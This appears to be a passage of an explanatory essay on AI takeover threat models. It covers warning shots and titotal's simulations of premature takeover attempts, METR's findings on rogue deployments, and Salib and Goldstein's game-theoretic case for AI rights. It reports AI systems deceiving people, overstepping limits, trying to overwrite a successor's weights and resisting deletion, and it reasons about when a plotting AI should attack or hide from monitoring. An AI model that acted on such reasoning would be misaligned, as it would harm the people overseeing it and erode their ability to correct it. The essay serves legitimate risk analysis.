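Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if basically all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. They might all seek power this way because every company relies on training methods with the same flaw. He doesn't assume that they would share a goal or act as a team.

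The argument that defenders will have AI of their own faces a serious problem if most of the best systems are misaligned. Defenders would then have to choose between strong AIs they can't trust and weaker ones they can. Researchers call the capability lost by choosing the safer system an "alignment tax", and attackers don't have to accept that loss. The local-power view therefore holds only if some of the best AIs are trustworthy, or if the trustworthy ones are nearly as good as the rest.

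However, widespread misalignment would not automatically unite the AIs against humans. Each would have a reason to stop the others from taking what it wanted for itself, and some might do better by siding with humans.

### How automation weakens the constraints

Several of the constraints on an AI exist because the economy still depends on human labour, so automation would weaken them even if the AI never improved.

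| What holds the AI back | How automation could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Factories, laboratories and weapons need human operators | Automated ones obey whoever controls their software |
| Employees can refuse orders or report them | AIs do more of the employees' work |
| Large purchases attract attention | AIs routinely buy and sell on behalf of companies |
| Processors are scarce | Data centres multiply, although demand for them grows too |
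| Research needs slow physical experiments | Robots run more experiments at once, but many still take time |

Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure to be much easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human workers, and he thinks far more infrastructure may be automated by the time AIs are capable enough to exploit it. Evidence that AIs can't extend their power beyond a local domain today therefore goes out of date as competition pushes companies to automate.

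Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to create new constraints. They think a growing share of human work will be specifying what AIs should do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers now monitor machines that replaced manual labour. Whether humans stay in charge this way depends on how well they understand what they are checking. Narayanan and Kapoor reject having a person approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. The same pressures could weaken the looser oversight they prefer.

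### When a company is not a local domain

An AI that secretly controlled a leading AI developer could extend its power well beyond that company, because other organizations use the company's models. It might be able to alter the next model before its release. Hospitals, banks and government offices would then install the altered model themselves and give it access to their files, so the AI would reach much of the economy without having to break into their systems.

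Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this danger. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and it is one reason they favour decentralisation. Their argument that power is hard to get is therefore much stronger in a world with many AI suppliers than in one with only a few.

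Customers could still limit the damage. If a hospital's AI can only summarise records, a corrupted version can do less harm than one that also orders drugs and manages backups. Customers can also test updates before installing them, or keep a second supplier. A second supplier is less useful if its models have the same hidden flaw, or if it built its models using the first supplier's.

### What AI agents could do in early 2026

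In early 2026, AI agents probably could not have kept control of even a single cluster if their developer had tried hard to stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides evidence for this from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

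METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. Its *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, which are the skills an AI needs once people start to resist it. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power.

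These conclusions support the local-power view only for companies that are looking for a problem and willing to act on it. A small deployment that nobody investigated might have lasted longer. The companies could also redact confidential information or withdraw from the exercise without public notice. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

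The assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. If the 3.6-month doubling time held, the tasks that AIs could complete with a 50% success rate were almost five times as long by late November. AIs may have improved more slowly at staying hidden than at writing software, and companies may have strengthened their defences.

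METR has also looked at whether AIs are starting to take over AI research, which bears on how easily a rogue system could improve itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

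## The view that AI power-seeking would fail early and in plain sight

Some people expect weak or badly made AIs to try to seize power before capable ones do, and expect their failures to alert everyone else. For example, an AI agent that tried to take over a computing cluster in early 2026 would probably have failed, and its developer would have learned something. A visible, survivable episode that reveals a larger danger is called a warning shot. On this view, there will be many warning shots before any AI is strong enough to succeed.

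In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that if AIs improve gradually and tend to have dangerous goals, signs of the problem should appear well before it could be catastrophic. He reasoned that an AI that could take over a country would come after many similar ones that could not. He doubted that people would continue with systems that kept failing in alarming ways, and he thought early signs would give them time to work on a solution.

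But no one can see that an AI is misaligned until it does something alarming. If misaligned AIs come at all, gradual progress means that weak ones will come first, though they may not be rash enough to reveal their misalignment.

### The worst forecaster attacks first

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues that the first AI to attempt a takeover would act rashly. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning, and gets them all killed. An AI plotting a takeover would have to predict how humanity would respond and whether untested technology would work, and it could not run many experiments without exposing itself. Different AIs would therefore disagree about how long they needed to prepare. The most overconfident one would attack first, and its failure would alert humans to the others.

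A simple simulation by titotal shows how strong this effect could be. It contains 1,000 AIs that are secretly plotting against humanity. Each needs 10 years to gather enough resources for an 80% chance of victory, but has to guess how long it needs, and attacks when that time is up. The guesses come from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12 years, so the typical AI is a decent forecaster, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. The first attack most commonly comes after about 3.8 years, and it didn't come anywhere near year 10 in any of the runs.

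An early attack is less certain when there are fewer plotters. Each AI has an even chance of guessing 10 years or more, which is long enough to be ready, so the chance that nobody attacks too early is 1 in 8 with three plotters and about 1 in 1,000 with 10. With 10 plotters, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too soon.

In a second version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. From the first release to the last, the time an AI actually needs falls from 10 years to one, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one. Early AIs are now the worst forecasters and also have a head start. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median first attacker struck 7.6 years too soon.

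It took some effort to find settings in which the AIs won. In those settings, AIs are released over 50 years, during which the time an AI needs to prepare falls from 100 years to one and the standard deviation of its estimate of that time falls from 10 years to 0.1. The last AI is ready around year 51. The first AI would attack before then only if it underestimated the time it needs by 49 years, or about five standard deviations, so the early AIs are still plotting when the late ones win. If the first AI needs only 70 years, an underestimate of 19 years is enough to ruin the later AIs' chances, and the first attack is again premature. So there may be no warning shots if AIs improve quickly and the early ones know they are very far from ready.

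titotal calls these models illustrative, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Each AI sticks to its first guess about when it will be ready, whereas a real AI that expected to be ready in year four could find that it was not and wait. The models also leave out how likely an early attack is to succeed. An attack in year nine might have nearly the same chance of success as one in year 10, in which case it would not serve as a warning. If a single AI could go from harmless to unbeatable within days, the others would have no time to try and fail first. titotal accepts this last point but considers such a jump extremely unlikely.

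### Reasons to act early

An AI can know that its chances are poor and still attack, because waiting is dangerous too. Its developers might discover its plans or shut it down, or a stronger AI with different goals might seize power first. Weak AIs have the most reason to hurry, since they can expect a better model to replace them soon.

The AI in the earlier example has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance next year. If it waits, its overall chance of success is 60% multiplied by the chance that it will still be running and free to act by then, so waiting beats attacking now only if that second chance is above one in six. An AI that expects to stay in service for years would wait, but one whose developer retires models every few months might not.

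Replacement matters less to an AI if its successor will want the same things, because it can leave the attempt to the successor, or if it gets most of what it wants by behaving. The AI most likely to act early is therefore one that wants something its developers won't give it and expects the next model to want something else. *Will there be warning shots?* mentions a laboratory result that hints at such behaviour, in which a version of OpenAI's o1 model tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The page is from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more powerful AI.

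Caution would not restrain every AI, since one that values resources linearly might attempt a takeover even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. After the first failure, other AIs planning takeovers might expect a crackdown and attack before they were ready, giving humans several more warnings.

### Reasons to wait

Nick Bostrom predicted the opposite, a "treacherous turn" in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once it is too strong to stop. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak AI gets more by trading with people than by fighting them, and that looking friendly gives its programmers less reason to switch it off or change its goals. Past a certain level of capability, it can take what it wants and resist shutdown, so it no longer has either reason to behave well.

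The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it harder to fake human values than to learn them, since a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. On his view, a young AI with bad values would give itself away, which some people call a "sordid stumble". But an AI may not need many lies. If doing good work gets it what it wants for now, it can do that work sincerely and keep quiet about its other aims. Goertzel's argument applies better to an AI that has to hide something it is already doing, such as running copies of itself on stolen processors.

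Carlsmith expects some warning shots, because weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them. But he expects fewer as AIs become more capable, even if they are no safer, because AIs that are better at strategy can better predict which attempts people will detect. Developers might conclude from the decline that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier incidents had come from stupidity and not from misaligned goals.

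This is a difficulty for Garfinkel's view, because it can happen even when progress is gradual. Carlsmith suggests that an AI may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see why getting caught is bad. If so, it could see the second soon after the first, and the period of clumsy, open power-seeking might be short or never happen.

Some sceptics of warning shots make a related argument that an AI would give one only if it were capable enough to do something frightening but not capable enough to succeed. They think this range is narrow, and that an AI within it would probably realise it could not yet win and wait. It would take an unusual AI, perhaps one with little to gain from waiting, to gamble on a slim chance of success and get partway there.

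The width of the range depends on what would frighten people. If only the capture of a country would, the range may be narrow, since taking over the world may not require much more capability. If killing a few people or embezzling a company's money would be enough, the range is much wider and includes many humans. How long AIs spend in the range also depends on the speed of progress. Suppose taking over the world requires eight times the capability needed to cause a serious scare. AIs would cross that gap in three years if their capability doubled every year, but in three months if it doubled every month.

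An AI might also misbehave without seeking world domination, for example by cheating at its job and hiding the evidence. That makes small scandals more likely. But if developers respond to each scandal by training away the visible misbehaviour, the misaligned AIs that remain will be those that wait before acting.

### A thousand systems or one

Titotal's argument depends on there being many plotters that make different mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 misaligned systems, each with a 1% chance per year of making a premature attempt. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them tries in a given year is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so at least one attempt is almost certain. If all 1,000 are copies that always decide alike, they effectively make one decision, and the chance of an attempt is 1%. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how many groups of systems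 decide independently.

| Groups that decide independently | Chance of at least one premature attempt in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Suppose a model runs as 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of trying to seize power. How often humans would see an attempt depends on the source of that risk. If it comes from a flaw in the model's judgement, every copy has the same flaw and they may all act together. If it comes from unusual circumstances, such as a message telling one copy that its developers are about to delete it, the copies are closer to 1,000 separate chances of an attempt. When copies act together, attempts are rarer but much larger, and the first warning shot would involve 1,000 attackers.

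Different companies' models are less independent than their number suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These models are old, however, and part of the correlation may come from how Spiro measures error, as the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular insight or misconception.

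Other tests also found that models make similar mistakes, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among larger models and among models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), AI systems consistently give that figure on a question humans disagree about, so it is unlikely to be an independent judgement. Misaligned AIs might agree just as closely about their chances of a successful takeover.

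Still, even quite strong correlation would usually not prevent a premature attack in titotal's first simulation. If the plotters' guesses have the same spread as before but correlate at 0.77, the first attack comes after about 6.9 years on average instead of 3.5, and the chance that every plotter waits the full 10 years is only about 4%. That chance rises to about 23% at a correlation of 0.95, and to 50% if all the guesses are identical. Because one odd AI out of 1,000 is enough to spoil the plan, the prediction of an early failure becomes doubtful only if the plotters are nearly identical or few.

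### Whether an AI knows its own chances

Independent systems are unlikely to make premature attempts if each can accurately assess its own readiness. If this ability cut each system's yearly chance of a premature attempt from 1% to one in a million, 1,000 independent systems would together have only a 0.1% chance per year of producing one.

Experiments suggest that AIs do not know themselves this well, or at least did not in 2025. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine coding contracts in turn. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. A model with perfect self-knowledge would have accepted half of the contracts and averaged a profit of 50 cents per offer. Every model was overconfident, and stayed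 overconfident after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given what they believed about their chances, so their mistakes came mainly from those beliefs. This is the kind of AI titotal has in mind, one that plans sensibly from a bad estimate. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for new estimates during longer programming tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, which makes it more plausible that a plotting AI would fail to correct its first guess.

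The errors can be large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents put their success rate at 77% after finishing their tasks, but the true rate was 22%. Suppose an AI would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 50%. If it were as overconfident as those agents, it would go ahead, and the attempt would fail almost four times out of five.

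Programming is a poor proxy for taking over the world, but it probably overstates how well AIs could predict their own success at a takeover. Models have seen countless examples of code that works and code that doesn't, whereas no AI has ever seen a successful takeover. But Barkan and colleagues warn that self-knowledge could improve rapidly. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling which tasks they could do, but successive Claude models did improve. Some models also became much more cautious after only a modest loss of confidence, so a single small setback might lead an AI to wait.

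Even perfect self-knowledge would prevent only the attempts an AI makes because it misjudges its chances. An AI that correctly estimates its chance of success at 2% may still try if it expects its developers to delete it tomorrow.

### Failed, noticed and understood

A failed attempt to seek power is a warning shot only if people notice it and understand it. An AI might try to copy itself to another computer, fail because it lacks a permission, and leave only one line in a log that nobody reads. Even if somebody later finds the line, they may put it down to a software bug. Understanding the attempt means knowing what the AI was trying to do and why, and being able to work out which other systems might do the same.

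People can fail to learn from many failed attempts, because they have to notice an attempt and then explain it correctly. Suppose 10 attempts fail, people notice each with a probability of 30%, and they correctly explain 20% of the ones they notice. They then have a 6% chance of learning what they need to know from each attempt, and about a 46% chance of learning it from at least one of the 10.

People were late to detect an AI agent break-out in July 2026. Detection may be getting harder, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening. But some attempts are noticed at once. During an AISI test, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage.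 It is less clear what this shows about power-seeking, because the model was apparently trying to pass a test that a mistake had made impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares are most pessimistic about whether AI companies would understand what had gone wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Carlsmith warns that this can backfire, much as punishment taught Cotra's imaginary AI Alex to cheat only where nobody would notice. Retraining after a warning shot would then make another one less likely without making the AI any safer.

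People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. titotal counts a catastrophe as a warning shot even if it was caused by criminals using AI or by a well-meaning AI making a mistake, since the public would be frightened either way. But if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Everyone would notice such a disaster but learn little from it about whether AIs seek power for themselves.

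A series of failures could be easier to interpret than a single one. titotal admits that people might laugh off an inept first attempt, but can't see how they would miss the danger if each attempt were a little stronger than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual escalation would have the opposite effect, because each attempt would be similar enough to the previous one that people would treat it as old news. They also argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. An investigator who could explain the first attempt would not have to wait for a stronger one, though people might still not change course.

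## The view that humans and misaligned AIs could coexist with limited AI power

A misaligned AI might gain some power and keep it indefinitely while humans keep theirs. People who expect this think trade and law would serve both sides better than conflict. Humans already live alongside powerful organisations whose goals differ from theirs. A tobacco company would like people to smoke more than is good for them, but it pays for its leaves and labour because it would be taken to court if it stole them.

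Humans and a misaligned AI could coexist even if the AI is competent and has ambitious aims. Peace would have to be worth more to the AI than an attempt to win everything, and each side would have to believe that the other will keep the peace. That belief may be hard to create even when peace would benefit both sides, because at least one of them may be unable to show that it will keep its word later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

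### Why each side might attack

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, which can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this pushes humans and misaligned AIs into conflict. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want the replacement. The old AI can't achieve its goals once it is gone, so it has a reason to resist. Since the police and perhaps the army would side with the owner, the AI also has a reason to see humans in general as opponents.

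Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player can either hold back or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. They leave out limited attacks because these invite retaliation. For example, an AI that killed only the executive who wanted to shut it down would soon face opposition from many more people.

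In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first and the humans' second. The numbers are only illustrative and are based on the assumptions that fighting destroys resources and that attacking is better than defending.

| AIs | Humans | No AI rights | Enforceable contracts and long-run trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Attack | Hold back | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
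| Hold back | Attack | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 3,000 / 3,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Without AI rights, the AIs do better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by leaving them alone. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players make each other worse off.

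Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect deletion. Giving them a right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. If humans kept exploiting the AIs' work but treated them a little better, the AIs would have to get more than 1,000 from obeying, or they would rebel. Humans would have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone, and then the AIs would attack. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The right would also only make humans worse off, so the AIs would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

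### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs some of the rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. An AI could then, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to disempower each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Small contracts don't have this problem, because the AI can sue a buyer who takes the vaccine and refuses to provide the computing time.

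Each completed trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking, so each side now does best by staying peaceful if the other does.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end for good, even an endless series is worth at most 3,000. Trading is worth more than the 5,000 from an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. An AI that expects humans to shut it down next year would therefore gain little from a legal right to trade with them for centuries.

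Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that violence remains a possible outcome even with trade. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The more valuable trade is, the less trust peace requires. If long-run trade is worth 5,001 to an AI, it should hold back only if it is at least 99.9% sure that humans will too. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 only 17%. They want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, partly to build this trust. Humans could exploit weak AIs, so choosing to pay them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of good intentions.

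There is some evidence that trade has this effect between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded. They also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade between countries to peace as to conflict. But those groups had similar abilities, and neither could easily replace what the other produced.

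### Whether AIs would keep needing humans

Trade protects humans only if it gives the AI something it could not get by winning. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that attacks gets 5,000 once, while an AI that trades gets 3 every round forever. But suppose a victorious AI could use what it captured to produce 2 every round by itself. Trade would then give it only 1 more per round, and would take more than 5,000 rounds to overtake an attack. If the AI could produce 3 by itself, trade would never overtake an attack.

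Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once human labour is worthless to AIs. They think this may take much longer than people expect, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, even if robots might do the job better, because controlling robots would use up chips.

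Humans lose this protection if they use up a resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. An AI short of energy would have a reason to seize the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that human work will pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the lorry, but most were no longer worth their feed. Unlike horses, humans own property they could sell or rent to AIs. But once AIs no longer need human workers, only the law or the threat of a damaging fight stops them from taking that property without paying.

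The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AIs would have a reason to respect human property. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it would not want to set a precedent that the strong may rob the weak, because it would later be the weaker party. Barnett expects AIs to integrate peacefully into the economy. A highly skilled AI could earn high wages and lawfully buy most of what it wanted, without risking a failed coup.

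This argument explains why AIs might want secure property rights for themselves, but it is a weaker reason to include humans, because AIs could adopt a rule that protects only AIs. European settlers in North America took land from Native Americans while maintaining strict property law among themselves. Barnett's argument is strongest if human and AI property are so entangled, through shared banks, courts and companies, that AIs could not rob humans without endangering their own savings.

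### Rights that make AIs more powerful

An AI with money could buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal could backfire this way. An AI that humans had some chance of defeating might trade peacefully for years, become unbeatable and then attack.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore make an AI's rights conditional on duties. The law might forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since a secret upgrade might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein also advise against giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves without limit. To discourage AIs from going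 to war, they suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over, which would hurt the AIs more than humans.

They think rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, because in their model moderately powerful AIs without rights attack almost immediately. Rights can then at worst delay the conflict and make it more destructive. But this conclusion depends on such AIs attacking if they have no rights. An AI might hold back even without rights because its aims are modest or its chance of success is too low. Giving such an AI property would create a risk without preventing a war.

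### Living under a much stronger AI

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make no difference to an AI that can reliably overpower humanity and gains nothing from trading with it. The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about very powerful AIs. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc. In four cases, each worse for the humans than the last, Thompson asks when the AI would refrain from stealing all of it.

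**Humans can impose sanctions.** A government can take back the stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example with fines or limits on its electricity. The AI will buy zinc rather than steal it if the punishment would leave it worse off than paying and it believes humans would carry the punishment out. Humans will do so only if punishing the AI harms them less than tolerating the theft, so the protection ends when enforcement becomes too burdensome, and it may never cover thefts too small to be worth punishing.

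**Rival AIs compete for human output.** Humans can no longer punish the local AI, but they can move some of their production to another AI's territory. The local AI takes only part of their zinc so that they will stay. It has no reason to limit what it takes if humans can't move, if the rivals collude or if it cares too little about the future. Thompson also assumes that the rival would take less, but not every rival would.

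**If a single AI has no rivals**, humans can neither punish it nor leave. The AI's interest in their future work protects them, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson used the same idea to explain why a settled dictator may tax people where a roving bandit would rob them. Suppose the AI can either steal 10 units of zinc now and only 2 in each later period, or tax people 6 units in every period. Stealing gets it 4 more units now but 4 fewer in each later period, so it will choose the tax if it values each period at least half as much as the one before. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

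**An AI with no long-term stake** has only one chance to take human output, perhaps because other AIs might soon replace it. Humans protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance. Thompson borrows this idea from a study of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. If buying zinc is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 5, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the value of the purchase by no more than 37.5%. If waiting reduces the value by more than that, the AI ignores the humans, who survive in poverty. For this to work, billions of people would have to coordinate to stop producing a surplus, and the AI could still take the mines, factories and stores that already exist.

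Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. If so, training AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers favour, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder. But such an AI would have less reason to become powerful in the first place.

An AI's patience protects humans only if the AI needs them to keep producing. Suppose the AI in the third case could steal everything and then run the mines with robots, getting 10 units in the first period and 7 in each later one, instead of 6 in every period. Stealing would get it more in every period, so no amount of patience would stop it. Thompson replies that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that humans might bribe it to limit side effects such as pollution. But an AI that doesn't need human workers may still want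 the land, energy and metal that humans are using, and it is unclear what humans could bribe it with.

Even where the model works, humans often survive without being in control. If an AI taxes people who can neither remove it nor escape, they have lost control of their future. Thompson says the same logic applies to slavery, since a patient AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves if this made them more productive. This is an argument against extinction, but humans would still be permanently disempowered. They are clearly in charge only when they can impose sanctions.

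### Paying early misaligned AIs to cooperate

Humans are in a much better position to bargain before any AI is strong enough to take over. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to use this advantage in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is a misaligned AI that strategically works against its developers. They focus on schemers with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

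An early misaligned AI would not benefit from a takeover by the stronger model that replaces it unless the two shared goals or the later AI chose to reward it. The early AI might try to influence its successor's goals during training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they intended even though they could work openly. Its best option could therefore be to help humans stay in control in return for payment.

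Under the proposed deal, the AI might show its developers how it could deceive them, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The developers would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of it until humans had tools good enough to check whether the AI had kept its side. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless. The deal doesn't require the AI to be conscious. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only have to act as if they can make deals.

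The main obstacle is that the AI may not believe the offer. Its developers control most of what it sees, so they could fake evidence of a payment. They could also learn its secrets during the negotiation, while the AI would forget the conversation. An AI has no legal standing to enforce a contract, which is one reason for the foundation. Developers could also build trust by making small payments immediately and adopting a policy on when they may lie to AIs.

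Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, illustrates how much distrust could weaken an offer to AIs. Suppose humans sincerely offer AIs half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that humans will keep the promise, and the AIs halve the offer's value again because they can't trust the evidence, it is worth only 12.5% of all future resources to them. The offer might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with a 20% chance. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up that much.

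He is more optimistic if the AIs have different goals, because they would also struggle to trust one another. If 20 AIs planned a takeover with a 20% chance of success and agreed to split the world equally, each could expect 1% of the world. If humans offered 3% to the first AI to expose the plot, an AI that saw only a 50% chance of receiving it would still do better by betraying the others, and humans might need to reward only that one informant.

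*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* raises further problems. An AI company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's distant future, and a government might strongly object if it tried. Humans also have trouble trusting an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover, since they can't immediately check it. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as a payment for evidence of misalignment. If AIs improve very fast, there may be little time between when developers can control them without paying and when they are too powerful for payment to deter them.

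Finnveden roughly estimated that a very ambitious deal, in which a leading AI company pledged 10% of its equity to pay AIs, would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. He warns against taking the figure at face value, but it suggests that such deals are a useful extra precaution and not a solution. They would also work mostly by revealing which AIs were dangerous. The company could then stop using those AIs, so a successful deal might end an AI's power instead of making it permanent.

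### How much control humans would keep

Humans can do better under peace than war and still lose most of what they have. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. But if the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. Both sides would then gain from a treaty that gave the AIs 90% and humans 10%.

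Finnveden notes that a tiny fraction of the universe's resources could give a trillion people good lives. But those people might have no influence over anything outside their share, or over whether they could keep it. Conversely, AIs could own a great deal while humans still wrote the laws, if AIs had a status similar to that of foreign companies. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can own property and enforce contracts in countries where they have no vote, though the two take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights.

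Carlsmith doesn't count power that humans knowingly choose to share as disempowerment, but it's hard to say whether humans are choosing to share power if they sign a treaty because they would probably lose a war. In his own examples of shared power, the AIs are too widely copied or too well armed to dislodge, so humans would be forced to accept the arrangement. This would be partial disempowerment, even if everyone called it peace. But it would fall short of his fifth premise if humans still governed, say, half the world's territory and could defend it. The ability to defend it matters more than the wording of the treaty, because a side that expects the balance of power to shift has less reason to trust the deal even before the shift happens.

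## The view that limited AI power would grow or lead to open conflict

A peaceful split of power between humans and a misaligned AI would last only if neither side could gain by upsetting it. Some people expect that one side could, even if the AI didn't want the whole world. The AI could use its power to get more. It might have to expand just to be safe from humans. Whichever side expected to become weaker might prefer to fight while it could still win.

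### Power that buys more power

An AI that controls some processors can sell the work they do and buy more processors with the money. It can also spend the money on research, security or lobbying, which may make the next purchase easier. If this continues, the AI's power won't stay local for long.

But growth doesn't threaten anyone's control if everyone else grows as fast. Suppose an AI holds 0.1% of the world's resources. If its holdings grow at the same rate as everyone else's, it will still hold 0.1% in a century. If the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's rises by 10% a year, it will hold half the world's resources in about 72 years. If that ratio doubles every year, it will take about 10 years.

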